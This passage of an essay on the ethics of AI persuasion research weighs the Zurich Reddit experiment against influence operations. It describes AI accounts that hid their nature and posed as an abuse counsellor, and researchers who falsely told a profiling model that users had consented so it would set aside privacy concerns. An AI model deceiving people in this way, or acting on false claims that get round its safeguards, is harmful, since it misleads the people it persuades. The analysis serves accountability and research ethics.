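| Do they know who is persuading them? | Mostly | Partly | No | They know the sponsor, perhaps not that it's an AI | No |
| Does anyone tell them afterwards? | Usually | Yes | Yes, at the end | No | No |
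| Independent review? | Yes | Yes | Yes, but only advisory | No | No |
| Live, contested topic? | Often | Sometimes | Often | Yes | Usually |
| People exposed | Hundreds or thousands | Hundreds or thousands | 1,061 posters and unknown numbers of readers | Up to millions | Potentially millions |
| Can anyone correct false beliefs? | Yes | Yes | Only partly | Rarely | No |
| Who gains? | Researchers and the public | Researchers and the public | Researchers, perhaps the public | The candidate | The government |

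Two of these tests matter most. Consent separates the first two columns from the rest, and it matters even when incomplete. Someone who signs up for a study of "online discussion" knows that researchers are watching her and may not have told her everything. She can leave, complain to a named university or ask what happened to her data. Members of r/changemyview could do none of this during the experiment.

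Consent can't be the only test, though, because ordinary campaigns canvass voters without asking for it first. An influence operation differs from an ordinary campaign by hiding who is behind the message. Voters who know that a text comes from a candidate can discount it, delete it or hold her to it. A campaign is harder to defend as ordinary if it lets voters think that a volunteer is typing when an AI is. CBS News reports that most US states don't require campaigns to tell voters when they are texting with an AI.

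The Zurich experiment fails both tests. For four months, accounts that hid who ran them made an organised effort to change people's minds, which is what an influence operation does. Unlike a state's operation, the accounts argued against whatever view a person had posted, so they weren't all pushing the public towards one side, and the team planned from the start to reveal what it had done. Those differences reduced the political harm, but not the harm to the person who had confided in a fake abuse counsellor. It seems fairest to call the experiment research that used an influence operation's methods.

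### Tests that leave doubt

Independent review is a weaker test than it sounds, because reviews vary so much. It protects participants only if the committee can refuse approval or the researchers follow its advice. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues needed approval from both an Oxford committee and a board at the UK AI Security Institute for their comparison with elite debaters. Yale's committee judged the political persuasion benchmark by Chen and colleagues exempt. Google DeepMind's manipulation study went through the company's own review board, which independent academics chair. A committee also reviewed the Zurich team's study, but the team ignored most of its advice.

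A contested topic doesn't make a study illegitimate either. Researchers can't learn much about political persuasion from topics nobody has a view on, and the December 2025 studies included conversations about real elections. Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) reports that David Rand told AFP that roughly one in ten respondents in Canada and Poland switched their voting intention, as did about one in 25 in the US. In Poland, that is about 210 of the 2,100 participants, a small number in a national election, and they may not have voted as they said they would. In the American experiment, different chatbots argued for each candidate, so much of the effect would have cancelled out. The researchers had also told participants in advance that they would be talking to an AI. If the same design were used on two million people, all hearing from one side, it would be hard to distinguish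 from a campaign.

A project's size affects how much harm it can do, but doesn't determine whether it is research or an influence operation. The comparison with debaters exposed 6,923 people to persuasion, far more than the number of posts the Zurich team answered. But the British researchers knew who all of those people were, while nobody knows how many people read the Zurich team's public comments on Reddit.

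That also determines whether anyone can correct the damage. In *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026), 749 American adults judged a series of claims, and a page at the end listed every claim they had rated and whether it was true. A forum can't give that kind of correction to people who read without posting. Removing the Zurich comments protected people who might have found them later, but someone who had read one in January and moved on would keep any belief she had formed from it.

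Researchers can also learn from debriefing whether they went too far. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) describes an experiment in which an AI adviser had a hidden incentive. The researchers first revealed the incentive and asked participants to rate how morally wrong it was on a seven-point scale, then explained the whole study. The Zurich team seems to have had no such feedback until the end. One moderator told The Atlantic that the researchers were "rather surprised" by the negative reaction.

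Asking who gains is the least reliable way to tell research from an influence operation, because the answer depends on motives. A researcher gets a publication and perhaps a better job, while a developer that studies persuasion may get a more persuasive product. A government could fund an ordinary experiment and use the results in its next operation.

### Guidance since the Zurich case

The Coalition for Independent Technology Research responded with *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest* (2025). The coalition asks ethics boards, journals and peer reviewers to be especially vigilant about research with generative AI, and rejects the idea that a new technology changes existing ethical principles. It also wants regulators and companies to make experiments on the public transparent, whoever runs them, and cites a Minnesota law on social media manipulation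 as a possible model.

The coalition believes that companies are probably running many more such experiments with even less oversight. It gives no evidence for this, but a platform that tests two versions of a chatbot on its users doesn't usually need an academic committee's permission. The coalition also worries that companies use such scandals to shut out independent researchers, who are often the only people checking on them. Its statement doesn't include rules specific to persuasion, such as how long a deception may last or which identities a bot may adopt. It would be sensible to add a ban on bots posing as victims or professionals in any study whose participants haven't consented.

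### What researchers publish

An ethical experiment can still produce something useful to a propagandist. Persuasion researchers have trained models to be more persuasive, compared prompts to find the most effective one, and collected conversations along with measurements of how much each one changed a person's views.

Publishing prompts seems the least dangerous of these. The most effective instruction in the *Science* study by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues was essentially to use plenty of facts and evidence, which any campaign manager might try early on. Publishing the study also helped people who wanted to limit persuasion. The researchers who found that disclosure could halve a chatbot's effect chose their policy issues from those on which the *Science* study had found strong persuasion.

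Data on which conversations persuaded people are more sensitive. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues released their code, their prompts, the data needed to reproduce their results and 24 example conversations. The UK AI Security Institute doesn't allow them to share the other transcripts, because many contain personal data and because someone could use transcripts labelled with persuasion outcomes to train persuasive models. They did release measurements computed from the withheld transcripts, such as the number of factual claims. Other researchers can therefore check the statistics, but not whether the software counted the claims correctly.

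Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind have been more open. They published their testing materials so others could run the same tests on other models, and they aim to release their data. The case for openness is stronger there because a manipulation test that only one company can run isn't much use to a regulator. But if the released data link each conversation to the participant's change of belief, they would raise the same concern about training.

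Some researchers try to limit misuse through how they present their findings. *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (2026) studies how readily models accept people's political arguments. It warns that someone could use the findings to write arguments that models will agree with or amplify, and it avoids offering them as advice. A political consultant can still work out that advice from the results.

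Releasing model weights needs the most caution. A model trained to persuade is ready to use, and once researchers publish its weights, they can't take them back or see who uses them. Because this training helps small models most, a release would mainly benefit people who can't use the best models. Researchers could instead let approved colleagues send questions to the model without giving them a copy.

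### How a developer could verify a researcher

An operator who wants a model's help can claim to be doing research, but that claim is weak evidence, because even real researchers can give a model false information. According to 404 Media, the Zurich team told the profiling model that the Reddit users had given informed consent and donated their data, so it should "not worry about ethical implications or privacy concerns". None of the users had consented.

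The pattern of requests also wouldn't have shown whether this was research or an influence operation. A developer watching the account would have seen profiles of strangers, arguments written in the voices of invented people, and a system that picked the best of 16 drafts. Random assignment wouldn't have been proof of research, because campaigns and advertisers also use it to compare messages.

Most persuasion research needs no special permission, since ordinary models will argue about tax or rail fares when asked. Verified access matters for the exceptions, such as an experiment that needs a model without its usual safeguards, as one of the conspiracy studies did, or one that trains a model on persuasion data. A developer granting that kind of access would need several things:

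- **Confirmation from the ethics committee itself.** The Zurich summary claimed approval, while the university described a set of non-binding recommendations. A phone call would have revealed the difference.
- **A named person and institution, with a duty to report changes.** The Zurich project's leader left the university between the review and the experiment.
- **Proof of consent.** The developer should see the consent form and, for work on a forum, written permission from its moderators.
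- **Technical limits.** The model could answer only through the study's own website, for an agreed number of participants and until an agreed date, so that nobody could connect it to social media accounts.
- **Records that an outsider can inspect.** Someone has to check that the study matches the plan.

The CITP Blog audit of ChatGPT's election answers shows that researchers can meet conditions like these in a realistic setting. Participants installed a browser extension that sent the researchers' questions through the participants' own accounts, under a protocol with a Princeton review number. But the researchers measured what ChatGPT told people and didn't try to change anyone's vote.

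Strict verification would shut out some honest people, because many researchers never go through an ethics committee. Retraction Watch's *Do you need informed consent to study public posts on social media?* cites a 2021 study that found only 13.9% of the Reddit research it examined mentioned ethics review, although much of that work just involves reading public posts. Journalists and small charities may have no committee to ask. A developer would also be deciding who may investigate its own products, and could find reasons to turn down a critic. An independent panel could decide instead, with a right of appeal.

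Verified access alone would not have stopped the Zurich experiment, because one of the models the team used, alongside GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was Llama 3.1 405B. Anyone with enough computing power can download and run that model without asking its developer. Verified access can keep models without safeguards and the most persuasive systems away from people who only claim to be researchers. The forum's moderators and the platform still have to detect people who use other models.
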